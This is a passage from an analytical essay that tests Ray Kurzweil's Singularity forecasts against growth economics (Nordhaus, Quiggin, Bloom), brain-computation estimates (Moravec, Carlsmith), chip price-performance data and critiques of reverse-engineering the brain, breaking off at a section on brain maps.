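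Nordhaus also tests whether computers were improving much faster than the statistics show. If they were, the industries that use them would seem to get more output from the same measured inputs. He found no broad rise of this kind up to 2014.

### Why cheaper computing need not speed up growth

When *The Singularity Is Near* came out, the Australian economist John Quiggin took Moore's law seriously but noted how little had changed outside computing (*Singularity draft review*, 2005). His copy of the book, for example, took six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

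Quiggin argues that the effect of cheap computing depends on its elasticity of demand, meaning how strongly purchases respond to price. If the price of computing halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same amount. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 per cent more. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 per cent less. As the price keeps falling, computing either comes to dominate the economy or becomes a nearly free service that hardly affects growth. Its share of the economy stays stable only if the elasticity is very close to 1.

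A sector contributes to growth in proportion to its share of output. Quiggin estimates that the rate of technical progress in digital communications rose from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990. A sector improving at that pace adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to the economy's growth if it accounts for 1 per cent of output, but 35 points if it accounts for half.

He thought the elasticity was slightly above 1 and suggested why it might stay near there. In weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing produces only steady improvement. If most problems eventually become like this, Moore's law could continue for decades without explosive growth. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near, but he would not rule out very rapid growth and thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for.

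Quiggin reissued the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, after realising that it covered the current debate about AI and growth. He posted it again in November, and *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied the argument to data centres. Demand for AI is growing fast as its price collapses, but he doubts that it will grow fast enough to repay the companies building the data centres. He thinks it slightly more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely unchanged, though he says no one can tell for sure.

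### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, turned this kind of reasoning into a model he could check against data. He first looked at 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929 and found that those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This slows total growth, but only by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Production matters more in his model, because only there can growth rise without limit. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms can replace one input with another. His two inputs are labour and information capital, such as computers and software. The growth rate of output is

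g = θ(h + k) + (1 − θ)n

where θ is capital's share of income, h is the rate at which information capital improves, k is the rate at which its quantity grows, and n is the growth of the workforce.

If the elasticity is below 1, scarce labour limits how much cheap information can raise output. Capital's share θ then shrinks towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce. If the elasticity is above 1, firms shift towards information capital and θ approaches 1. The economy reinvests part of its output in more of this capital, which is also improving, so growth speeds up. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* points out that this acceleration occurs even though the rate of innovation stays constant. With θ close to 1, output follows a double exponential, like computing power in Kurzweil's model.

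In one simulation, Nordhaus assumes an elasticity of 1.25, capital that improves by 10 per cent a year and a constant workforce. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Labour's share of income shrinks, but by year 80 wages are growing by 200 per cent a year, because the economy is so large that even a tiny share of it is substantial.

He then tests for six signs that the US economy is on this path.

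| What Nordhaus examines | What the model requires | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital | Above 1 | Ambiguous: near 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: slower since 1970 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Capital stock relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative: slowly falling since 1960 |
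| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but still small |
| Productivity outside information technology | Rising rapidly, if statistics hide the gains | Negative |

Two tests are positive, but Nordhaus considers both weak. He counts the Singularity as having arrived when growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, this happens once capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. If the trend since 2000 continues, capital's share would reach that level in 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level.

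The version Nordhaus published in 2021 changes the list slightly. It adds wage growth, which should be accelerating but has slowed, according to a summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the article.

Capital's share has kept rising since Nordhaus wrote. The Tribune reports that labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, leaving 47 per cent for everything else. If that remaining share keeps growing by 0.47 points a year, the trend Nordhaus used, it will reach 80 per cent in about 2096. The record low is consistent with his model but hardly changes the date he projected.

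These tests would work well if the economy approached a Singularity gradually, with a constant elasticity, but they are much less informative about a sudden change in what machines can do. Nordhaus notes that cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while a drone with no pilot removes the limit on output per pilot. His data come from decades in which computers mostly helped workers and seldom replaced them entirely. A machine that could do any job might raise the elasticity within a few years, without any sign in the earlier data.

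### More researchers for each advance

Growth can stay constant while the research behind it gets much harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. In their best-known example, Moore's law, doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers when they wrote as in the early 1970s. They found research productivity falling across the industries, products and firms they studied.

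Research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). To keep density doubling every two years, the industry therefore had to double its research effort about every ten years. At this rate, it would need roughly eight times as many researchers in 2045 as in the mid-2010s to maintain that pace.

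An equation that Jones introduced in 1995 shows what this means for Kurzweil's law. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives it in full. Without the term for researchers who duplicate each other's work, it is

dA/dt = δ·L·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers, and δ a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder each advance makes the next. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·L/A^β, which stays constant only if A^β rises as fast as L. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and research effort by 6.8 per cent, so β is roughly 0.068/0.35, or 0.2. Each doubling of density therefore requires about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before.

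Kurzweil's model in effect sets β to zero, so rising effort should speed up the growth rate itself. An 18-fold increase in researchers would then have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but it only kept that time from getting longer. Exponential progress of this sort depends on exponentially rising effort, and will slow when the industry can no longer find or afford the researchers it needs.

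*Must-Read*, a comment from the research group Equitable Growth, questions whether ideas are harder to find. After 25 doublings, chips are more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the latest doubling adds far more transistors than the first did. Measured this way, each researcher has become almost two million times more productive. This is a good reason not to say that ideas are running out, but it does not support Kurzweil's dates, which depend on how quickly doublings come. Bloom and his colleagues measure that speed. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that economists are now arguing over whether AI research has the same problem.

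In 2005 Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, concluded that innovation per head had peaked in 1873 and declined since. He took more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. Kurzweil called the list arbitrary. The futurist John Smart objected that much modern innovation is hidden inside complicated machines, where historians overlook it. Historians also need time to recognise which innovations mattered, which lowers the count for recent decades.

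Dividing by population also has a large effect. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so innovation per person could have fallen by three-quarters while the total still rose. Huebner's result is consistent with each person contributing less to progress, as Bloom and his colleagues found for researchers, but it cannot show that total progress has slowed.

### The very long run

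The best economic evidence for acceleration covers a much longer period. In a 1993 paper, the economist Michael Kremer examined population going back a million years. According to Ord's summary, Kremer found that the population growth rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people, who have still more ideas. If P is population and c is a constant, then dP/dt = c·P², and each doubling takes half as long as the last. This growth is faster than Kurzweil's double exponential and leads to a mathematical singularity.

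The pattern broke in the twentieth century. World population was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the mid-1960s, when it stood at 3.3 billion. It is now more than 8 billion. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to population, as Kremer described, the rate would be about 5 per cent, but it is below 1 per cent. Richer families chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more inventors. Some commenters on Nordhaus's article therefore think that past acceleration came from population growth and will not resume. It might resume if machines could do the research that a larger population would have done, but then the acceleration would depend on strong AI and could not be used to predict when strong AI will arrive.

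Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, sees the same history as a series of steps. In his account, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years or so under industry. The growth rate was fairly steady within each era and jumped at the transitions, about 250-fold at the first and 60-fold at the second. Another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought this might happen within this century and that machine intelligence was the most likely cause, but he called the evidence weak because it consists of only two transitions.

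Steady growth since 1890 is evidence against Kurzweil's claim of smooth acceleration, but not against Hanson's view that growth speeds up in steps and stays roughly constant until the next growth mode begins. If Hanson is right, nobody could use economic statistics to predict when the next mode will begin.

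## How much computing a brain's work needs

Kurzweil dates the arrival of human-level machines by comparing the falling price of computing with an estimate of how much computing the brain does, rather than by using economic growth. His second premise, that cheap hardware will match the brain, therefore depends on the brain's capacity and the rate at which computing gets cheaper.

### Kurzweil's estimate

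In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil counts the connections between neurons, because he thinks most of the brain's calculation happens there. He multiplies three round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

From his fitted curve for the price of computing, he concluded that this capacity would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. He multiplied the capacity by ten billion people to get 2 × 10^26 for the whole human race, and expected that much computing to cost $1,000 around 2049.

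A calculation here is roughly what one connection does in an artificial neural network. The connection multiplies an incoming signal by its strength and adds the result to the total that reaches the next neuron. The figure of 200 a second is based on every connection being busy all the time. If the average connection carried only one signal a second, the same formula would give 10^14 calculations a second.

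Kurzweil calls his estimate conservatively high. He adds that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years, because computing power grows exponentially. How many years depends on the growth rate.

### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing needs without deciding what a single neuron computes. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it takes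 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. The estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each cell.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weak step in Moravec's estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier version in which he scaled by number of neurons instead of by size and got 10^13. His 1998 chapter gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, which would give 10^12. The choice between size and neuron count can therefore change the answer a hundredfold. Both versions also assume that the tissue behind language or planning is no harder to imitate than the tissue that detects edges.

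### Carlsmith's range

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) is a much longer investigation, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions of numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. The report compares four methods of estimating how much computing would match the brain.

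The mechanistic method estimates how much computing it would take to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to do the tasks the brain does. The estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, most of it for the electrical pulses that neurons send one another and the changes in connections that produce learning. Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other signals, such as slowly spreading chemicals, would add much.

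The functional method, like Moravec's, estimates the whole brain's computing needs by scaling up from a part that artificial systems can already imitate. Carlsmith gives it less weight because nobody is sure what the visual cortex is doing or how closely the models match it. Some recent neural network models of retinal cells suggest higher numbers than the mechanistic method does, but he considers them weak evidence.

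The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform more operations per second than that.

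The communication method measures how much information the brain moves. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly, but the research group AI Impacts had tried a version of it. The group's *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the brain performs between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how often a signal passes along a link in a network. The upper figure was within a factor of ten of the supercomputers of the time.

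Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do the brain's work, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 per cent. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

The estimates differ so much partly because they count different things: an event at a connection, a line of efficient code, an arithmetic operation, or a message. They also rest on different assumptions about how much biological detail matters. Some of Carlsmith's experts started from simple models of neurons and wanted evidence before adding detail, while others started from the full biophysics of the cell and wanted evidence before removing any. Existing experiments cannot settle this because nobody can record all of one neuron's inputs at once, and even complete access might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas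 and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and alter, and failed to recover how it processes information.

None of the four methods gives the minimum amount of computing needed, either. A machine might do the brain's work with far less computing than the brain uses, as a pocket calculator does when it performs long division.

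Kurzweil has lowered his estimate over time. He used 10^16 calculations a second in 2005 and about 10^14 in 2024. The 2024 figure is the same as Moravec's and a two-hundredth of Kurzweil's 2001 estimate. In an interview with Science Friday, he gave an even lower figure of about a trillion (10^12) to match people, though he may have misspoken.

### How fast computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips bought between 2023 and 2025 rose by about 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then grew at close to a doubling a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An Epoch AI study of earlier graphics processors found longer doubling times, 2.5 years for all models and 2.1 for those used in machine learning.

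Kurzweil's recent figure for growth in computing per dollar is a doubling about every sixteen months. In his 2024 book, he writes that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which fits that rate over eighteen years. His 2001 curve predicted a 220,000-fold gain over the same period. By his own figures, progress fell short of the curve by a factor of about 20.

The growth rate determines how much an error about the brain matters:

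| Performance per dollar doubles every | Delay if the brain needs 100 times more |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 16 months (Kurzweil, 2024) | 8.9 years |
| 1.7 years (Epoch AI, 2023–2025) | 11.5 years |
| 2.5 years (Epoch AI, all earlier graphics processors) | 16 years |

Carlsmith's range from 10^13 to 10^17 covers a factor of 10,000. This makes the date uncertain by 13 years at one doubling a year, or by 23 years at Epoch AI's latest rate. Kurzweil is right that, with exponential growth, even a huge uncertainty about the brain shifts the date by only a modest number of years, but 23 years is longer than the 16 he leaves between human-level machines and the Singularity.

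### Checking the curve against real chips

Kurzweil's curve gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 in 2023, 5 × 10^16 in 2025 and 10^17 in 2026. How a real chip compares depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) compares all chips at 32 bits, about seven significant digits, for consistency. Newer chips run much faster at 16 or 8 bits, which is usually precise enough for neural networks. Low precision is the fairer test of Kurzweil's curve because his figures after 2000 assume cheap neural network calculations.

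The data-centre chip in the table is Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI prices at $30,000 in 2023. It performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. At 32 bits it performs 6.7 × 10^13, the speed Epoch AI lists for the H200, a later version with the same processor and more memory. The consumer chip is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for gaming computers that went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999. It performs about 1.05 × 10^14 operations per second at 32 bits. The last row converts Epoch AI's average for all AI chips sold in late 2025 into 8-bit operations.

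| Hardware | Precision | Operations per second per $1,000 | Shortfall against the curve that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2023 | 32-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 4,800 times |
| H100, 2023 | 16-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | 330 times |
| RTX 5090, 2025 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 | 960 times |
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 8-bit | 1.8 × 10^14 | 290 times |

The RTX 5090 at its launch price falls short of the curve's figure for 2026 by a factor of about 2,000. Adjusting for inflation cuts each shortfall by nearly half, because Kurzweil used constant dollars and his $1,000 from 2001 is worth more than $1,800 today. But the table leaves out the rest of the computer and uses peak speeds that real programs rarely reach, and correcting for these would widen the shortfalls. No reasonable adjustment closes the gap. Even if every bit counted as a separate calculation, $1,000 spent on average AI chips in late 2025 would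 buy about a thirty-fifth of the computing the curve predicts.

Kurzweil's own figures also fall far below the 2 × 10^16 calculations per second that he had expected $1,000 to buy by around 2023. He told Science Friday that a dollar buys 135 billion calculations per second, and Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives his figure as half a trillion. For $1,000, that is 1.35 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^14.

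Whether cheap hardware has matched the brain therefore depends on which estimate of the brain is right. At the average 8-bit price of late 2025, the chips would cost roughly this much:

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $110,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | $60,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | $6,000 |
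| Moravec, 1998, and Kurzweil, 2024 | 10^14 | $600 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic range | 10^13 to 10^17 | $60 to $600,000 |

By Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the computing a brain needs, his date of 2023 was badly wrong. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second around the end of 2037, when he expected the same capacity to cost a cent. By his much lower 2024 estimate, the prediction came true at about the right time, but only because his earlier overestimate of the brain's needs offset his overestimate of how fast computing would improve.

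Moravec did better with the same kind of argument. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s. A single RTX 5090 meets his figure of 10^14, even at 32 bits. His forecast was right if his estimate of the brain's computing power is correct, but the card's speed doesn't show whether it is.

### From one brain to the Singularity

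Kurzweil's date of 2045 also comes from a hardware calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his 2005 book. Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and $1,000 to buy at least 10^17 calculations per second soon afterwards. On these figures, the computers produced each year in the early 2030s would match the capacity of all human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, which would make a year's production a billion times as powerful as all human brains. He considered this change large enough to call the Singularity.

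AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil doesn't explain why the singularity should come when machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than when they first equal it. His predicted date depends on this threshold, which looks arbitrary.

The timing depends even more on the growth rate. According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025. These chips can perform about 3 × 10^22 operations per second at 8 bits, equivalent to three million brains on Kurzweil's 2005 estimate or 300 million on his 2024 one. If spending reaches $1 trillion a year and performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, a year's production will reach 10^26 operations per second around 2041, about a decade later than Kurzweil predicted. But $1,000 will not buy that much computing until the 2090s. Using the 2024 estimate of the brain, the equivalent dates are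 about 2030 and the early 2080s.

Kurzweil can reply that the rate of improvement will rise, as his law requires. The recent spurt from Blackwell chips is too short to show whether it is rising. His date for human-level hardware could still be right under a slower trend, because estimates of the computing a brain's work needs vary widely enough to cover the difference. The 2045 date is harder to defend, since it requires the computing that $1,000 buys to double some forty more times within twenty years.

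### Memory and training

A brain-sized program would need memory as well as speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes. A single RTX 5090 card meets his requirement for speed but has only 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 3,000 cards to hold that much. Kurzweil's 2005 figure was far lower, 10^13 bits, which would still fill about 40 cards. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program rebuilt the simulated anatomy at every step. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the memory of AI chips doubled every four years and their speed every 2.3 years, so memory may limit such programs for longer than speed does.

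The brain estimates also cover only running a mind that already exists. They leave out training, which produces a capable program by running it repeatedly on examples and adjusting it each time. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

A similar calculation for a person starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, a brain performs 10^24 operations in its first billion seconds, or about 32 years. The RTX 5090 would need about 300 years to perform that many, and a thousand H100s at their full 16-bit speed would need less than two weeks. This assumes that a machine could learn as much from each operation as a person does, and that it needs no substitute for the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. If either assumption is wrong,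 training could take far more operations.

Moravec saw an advantage in this split, because large computers at a factory could do the training once and the makers could then copy the result into any number of cheaper machines. Many people could therefore afford to run a human-level program once a brain's worth of computing costs $1,000, but the first such program might come earlier or later, depending on what its developers can spend on training. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17 operations per second, twenty times Kurzweil's highest estimate for the brain.

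Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" in both 2001 and 2005, because a machine also needs the right organisation and content, which he calls the software of intelligence. The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how large the gap between hardware and software can be. Biologists had mapped its 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections by 1986. At Kurzweil's rate of 200 calculations per second for each connection, its nervous system does 1.4 million calculations per second, about as many as a mid-sized computer of 1980 by Moravec's figures. Yet Carlsmith wrote in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

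## Where the software of intelligence would come from

Kurzweil's third premise is that researchers will find the software of human intelligence, although even a roundworm is hard to simulate. In his 2001 essay, he describes two main ways to do it. One is to train large neural networks until they can read, and then let them read everything. The other, which he calls "the most compelling scenario", is to reverse engineer the brain by working out its methods from its structure and copying them.

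### Scanning the brain for its methods

The plan begins with a brain scan. In the simplest kind, which destroys the brain, a technician freezes it, cuts it into very thin slices and records every neuron and connection in each slice. Kurzweil pointed to Andreas Nowatzyk of Carnegie Mellon University, who planned to scan a mouse's nervous system at a resolution finer than 200 nanometres. Scanners that work from outside the skull would also improve. By 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, examine each neuron up close and transmit the data by radio. Kurzweil expected researchers to be able to map every neuron and connection in a human brain by the third decade of the century.

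Researchers would then model each region, find the algorithm it runs and rebuild that algorithm on faster hardware. Because the wiring within a region is repetitive, they would not have to copy every connection. Kurzweil's main example is Lloyd Watts's model of the brain's sound-processing system, which has five parallel pathways based on studies of particular cell types. The model could locate and identify sounds in real time, much as people do. According to Kurzweil, such simulations need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could in theory perform.

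Kevin Shapiro, a neuroscience researcher who reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* for *Commentary* magazine, thought Kurzweil was confusing data with understanding. Kurzweil replied in a letter to the magazine that the quantity and precision of data about the brain were doubling every year. He cited a simulation of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The cerebellum has billions of intricate networks, but only a few genes control their design. Shapiro answered that twice as much data does not bring twice as much understanding. Anatomists had described the cerebellum's repeating pattern more than a century earlier, but researchers still largely did not know what the region contributes to thought.

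### How much design a genome can hold

Kurzweil uses the size of the human genome to argue that the brain is simple enough to reverse engineer. The genome has about three billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities and carries two bits, so the genome holds about 750 million bytes. In 2001 Kurzweil rounded this up to a billion bytes, called most of it redundant, and put the initial design of the brain at about 100 million bytes. By 2010 he estimated that the whole genome could be compressed to 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and equated that half with a million lines of code.

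An adult brain contains far more information than this. Kurzweil's hardware estimate assumed 10^14 connections among 10^11 neurons. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a list of where every connection leads would need

10^14 × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits ≈ 460 trillion bytes.

That is more than four million times his 2001 estimate for the design. The genome therefore cannot list the connections one by one, so it must contain general rules that cells apply repeatedly, while chance and experience determine the details. Kurzweil calls the result a "probabilistic fractal".

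Myers, the biologist who also criticised Kurzweil's milestone chart, attacked this argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* in 2010, after the press reported that Kurzweil expected reverse engineering within a decade. Myers argues that the genome is closer to data than to a program for making a brain, and that the program is development itself, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a small protein active in the brain. Biologists had to discover by experiment that RHEB activates one group of proteins and inhibits another, because its sequence of 184 amino acids does not reveal this. In a note added to the original post on Freethought Blogs, Myers accepts that people could in principle build an artificial brain. He objects to Kurzweil's timetable and to his account of the biology.

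Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from DNA. He had used the genome only to set an upper limit on the complexity of the brain's initial design, in answer to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He said the methods would come from brain scans.

If K stands for the length of the shortest complete description of something, the limit he needs is roughly

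K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(cell machinery and chemistry) + K(surroundings).

Kurzweil counts only the first term on the right. Myers is correct that the others matter, though they may not add much, because genes specify most of the cell's machinery and physicists can state the basic laws of chemistry briefly. Kurzweil's conclusion that the newborn brain follows from fairly compact rules therefore still holds. But a short description can be very hard to use. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet a beginner who has read them still doesn't know how to play well. A program that grew a brain from its genome would have to simulate the chemistry of development, which might take far more computing than simulating the finished brain.

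Compression alone also does not justify Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes, because specialised programs can losslessly reduce the genome only to about 600 million bytes. However, Chris Rands and colleagues at Oxford estimated in 2014 that natural selection preserves about 8 per cent of human DNA, which would be some 60 million bytes. Kurzweil's figure is reasonable if most of the rest does nothing useful.

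Myers had named protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, as an essential first step that nobody had taken. In 2020 DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins it was tested on with high accuracy. It had learned from known structures, without any complete theory of how proteins fold. Myers's forecast still held, because by 2020 no program could deduce everything a protein does from its sequence. But engineers had got past one of the obstacles he named without first gaining the understanding he thought they needed.

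### A hierarchy of pattern recognisers

In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil described what he thought was the brain's main algorithm. An article drawn from the book, Kurzweil (2012), starts from the ability to represent an arrangement of parts with a symbol and use that symbol as a part of something larger. He locates this ability in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview with O'Keefe (2013), he said the whole neocortex runs the same algorithm. Its basic unit is a module of roughly 100 neurons that learns to recognise one pattern, and there are about 300 million of them.

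When someone reads the word "apple", low-level modules respond to the strokes in each letter. Their signals activate modules for the letters, which in turn activate one for the word. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge covers the "e", the word module makes the "e" module respond to weaker evidence. Kurzweil believes that the same process, repeated at higher levels, produces most human thought.

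Some experiments support the idea of a common algorithm. Neuroscientists rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that area developed responses to lines and edges. One region can therefore take on some of another's work, though regions still differ in their cell types and layers. Kurzweil's numbers are also rough, since his modules would contain 30 billion neurons, nearly twice as many as anatomists count in the human cerebral cortex.

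The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that recognising patterns belongs to perception and does not explain imagination, intention or pain. Gary Marcus, a psychologist, noted that engineers had already built many programs along similar lines, which had often performed poorly. The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel summarised Kurzweil's recipe as "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn", and thought this hardly amounted to the secret of human thought. The recipe does leave out nearly everything about how the brain works, but it is a fair description of how engineers later made language models.

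Kurzweil wanted the software to learn using hierarchical hidden Markov models, which infer an unseen sequence, such as words, from an observed one, such as sounds. Genetic algorithms would adjust the models' settings by generating many variants and keeping the best. He had used both methods in speech recognition, and he was unimpressed by neural networks. A few weeks before his book *How to Create a Mind* appeared in November 2012, a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon turned to that method instead.

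### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known objection to Kurzweil's third premise in October 2011. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs their argument, the software could come from understanding the brain in detail, from duplicating a brain, or from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

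They expected a "complexity brake" to slow attempts to understand the brain. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that neuroscientists find more variation between neurons the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as knowledge grows. Discoveries also don't come on schedule. Neuroscientists could not have predicted when they would find that connections between neurons strengthen with use or that the adult brain can reorganise itself.

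Duplicating a brain would not avoid the problem, because the builders would still have to know how its parts behave. Allen and Greaves compared the task to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete anatomical diagram. They were equally doubtful about building intelligence from scratch, since AI programs of the time worked only in narrow fields. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces their conclusion that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

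The brake could cancel exponential progress in neuroscientists' tools. If their tools doubled in power each year but each new level of understanding took twice as much work as the last, they would advance by a steady one level a year. The New England Skeptical Society (NESS, 2010) had made a related point a year earlier. It argued that the work of understanding the brain gets more complex as it proceeds, unlike sequencing the human genome, where the last tenth was about as hard as the first and faster machines shortened the work in proportion.

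Kurzweil published his reply a week later. At the start of Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, he complains that Allen and Greaves cite only his 2001 essay and ignore the arguments in his 2005 book. He then answers their main points:

1. Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil compares it to thermodynamics, in which the motion of each molecule is unpredictable but a gas as a whole behaves predictably.
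2. They had said that software improves slowly. Kurzweil cites a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the other 43,000.
3. They had claimed that evolution precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. Kurzweil answers that the genome is far too small to hold a separate design for each circuit, so the brain must repeat a limited number of designs.
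4. They had assumed that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up. He says that he wants to learn how its modules process information and then use those methods in AI, much of which had already advanced with little help from neuroscience.
5. They had said that progress in neuroscience was too slow. Kurzweil calls this the pessimism of scientists absorbed in their current difficulties. Halfway through the fifteen-year human genome project, researchers had sequenced only 1 per cent, but seven more doublings were enough to finish it.

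His third point is the strongest. Ridley, a science writer who reviewed the 2012 book, found a similar answer persuasive because the brain repeats basic circuits many times. But repetition doesn't make a circuit easy to understand, as the cerebellum shows. The genome project is a weaker example, for the reason the New England Skeptical Society gave. The planning problem shows that algorithms can improve very quickly when people already know exactly what a program should calculate, but nobody had a similarly exact description of intelligence.

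AI Impacts considers the dispute unresolved because Allen and Greaves offer no measure of how fast neuroscience or AI is advancing or how far each has to go. Slow progress could still be fast enough to reach a particular goal by 2045.

### What the brain maps reproduce

Lincoln Cannon (2011) challenged their argument on different grounds in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, pointing out that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Since then, neuroscientists have mapped enough brain tissue to test this on small animals.

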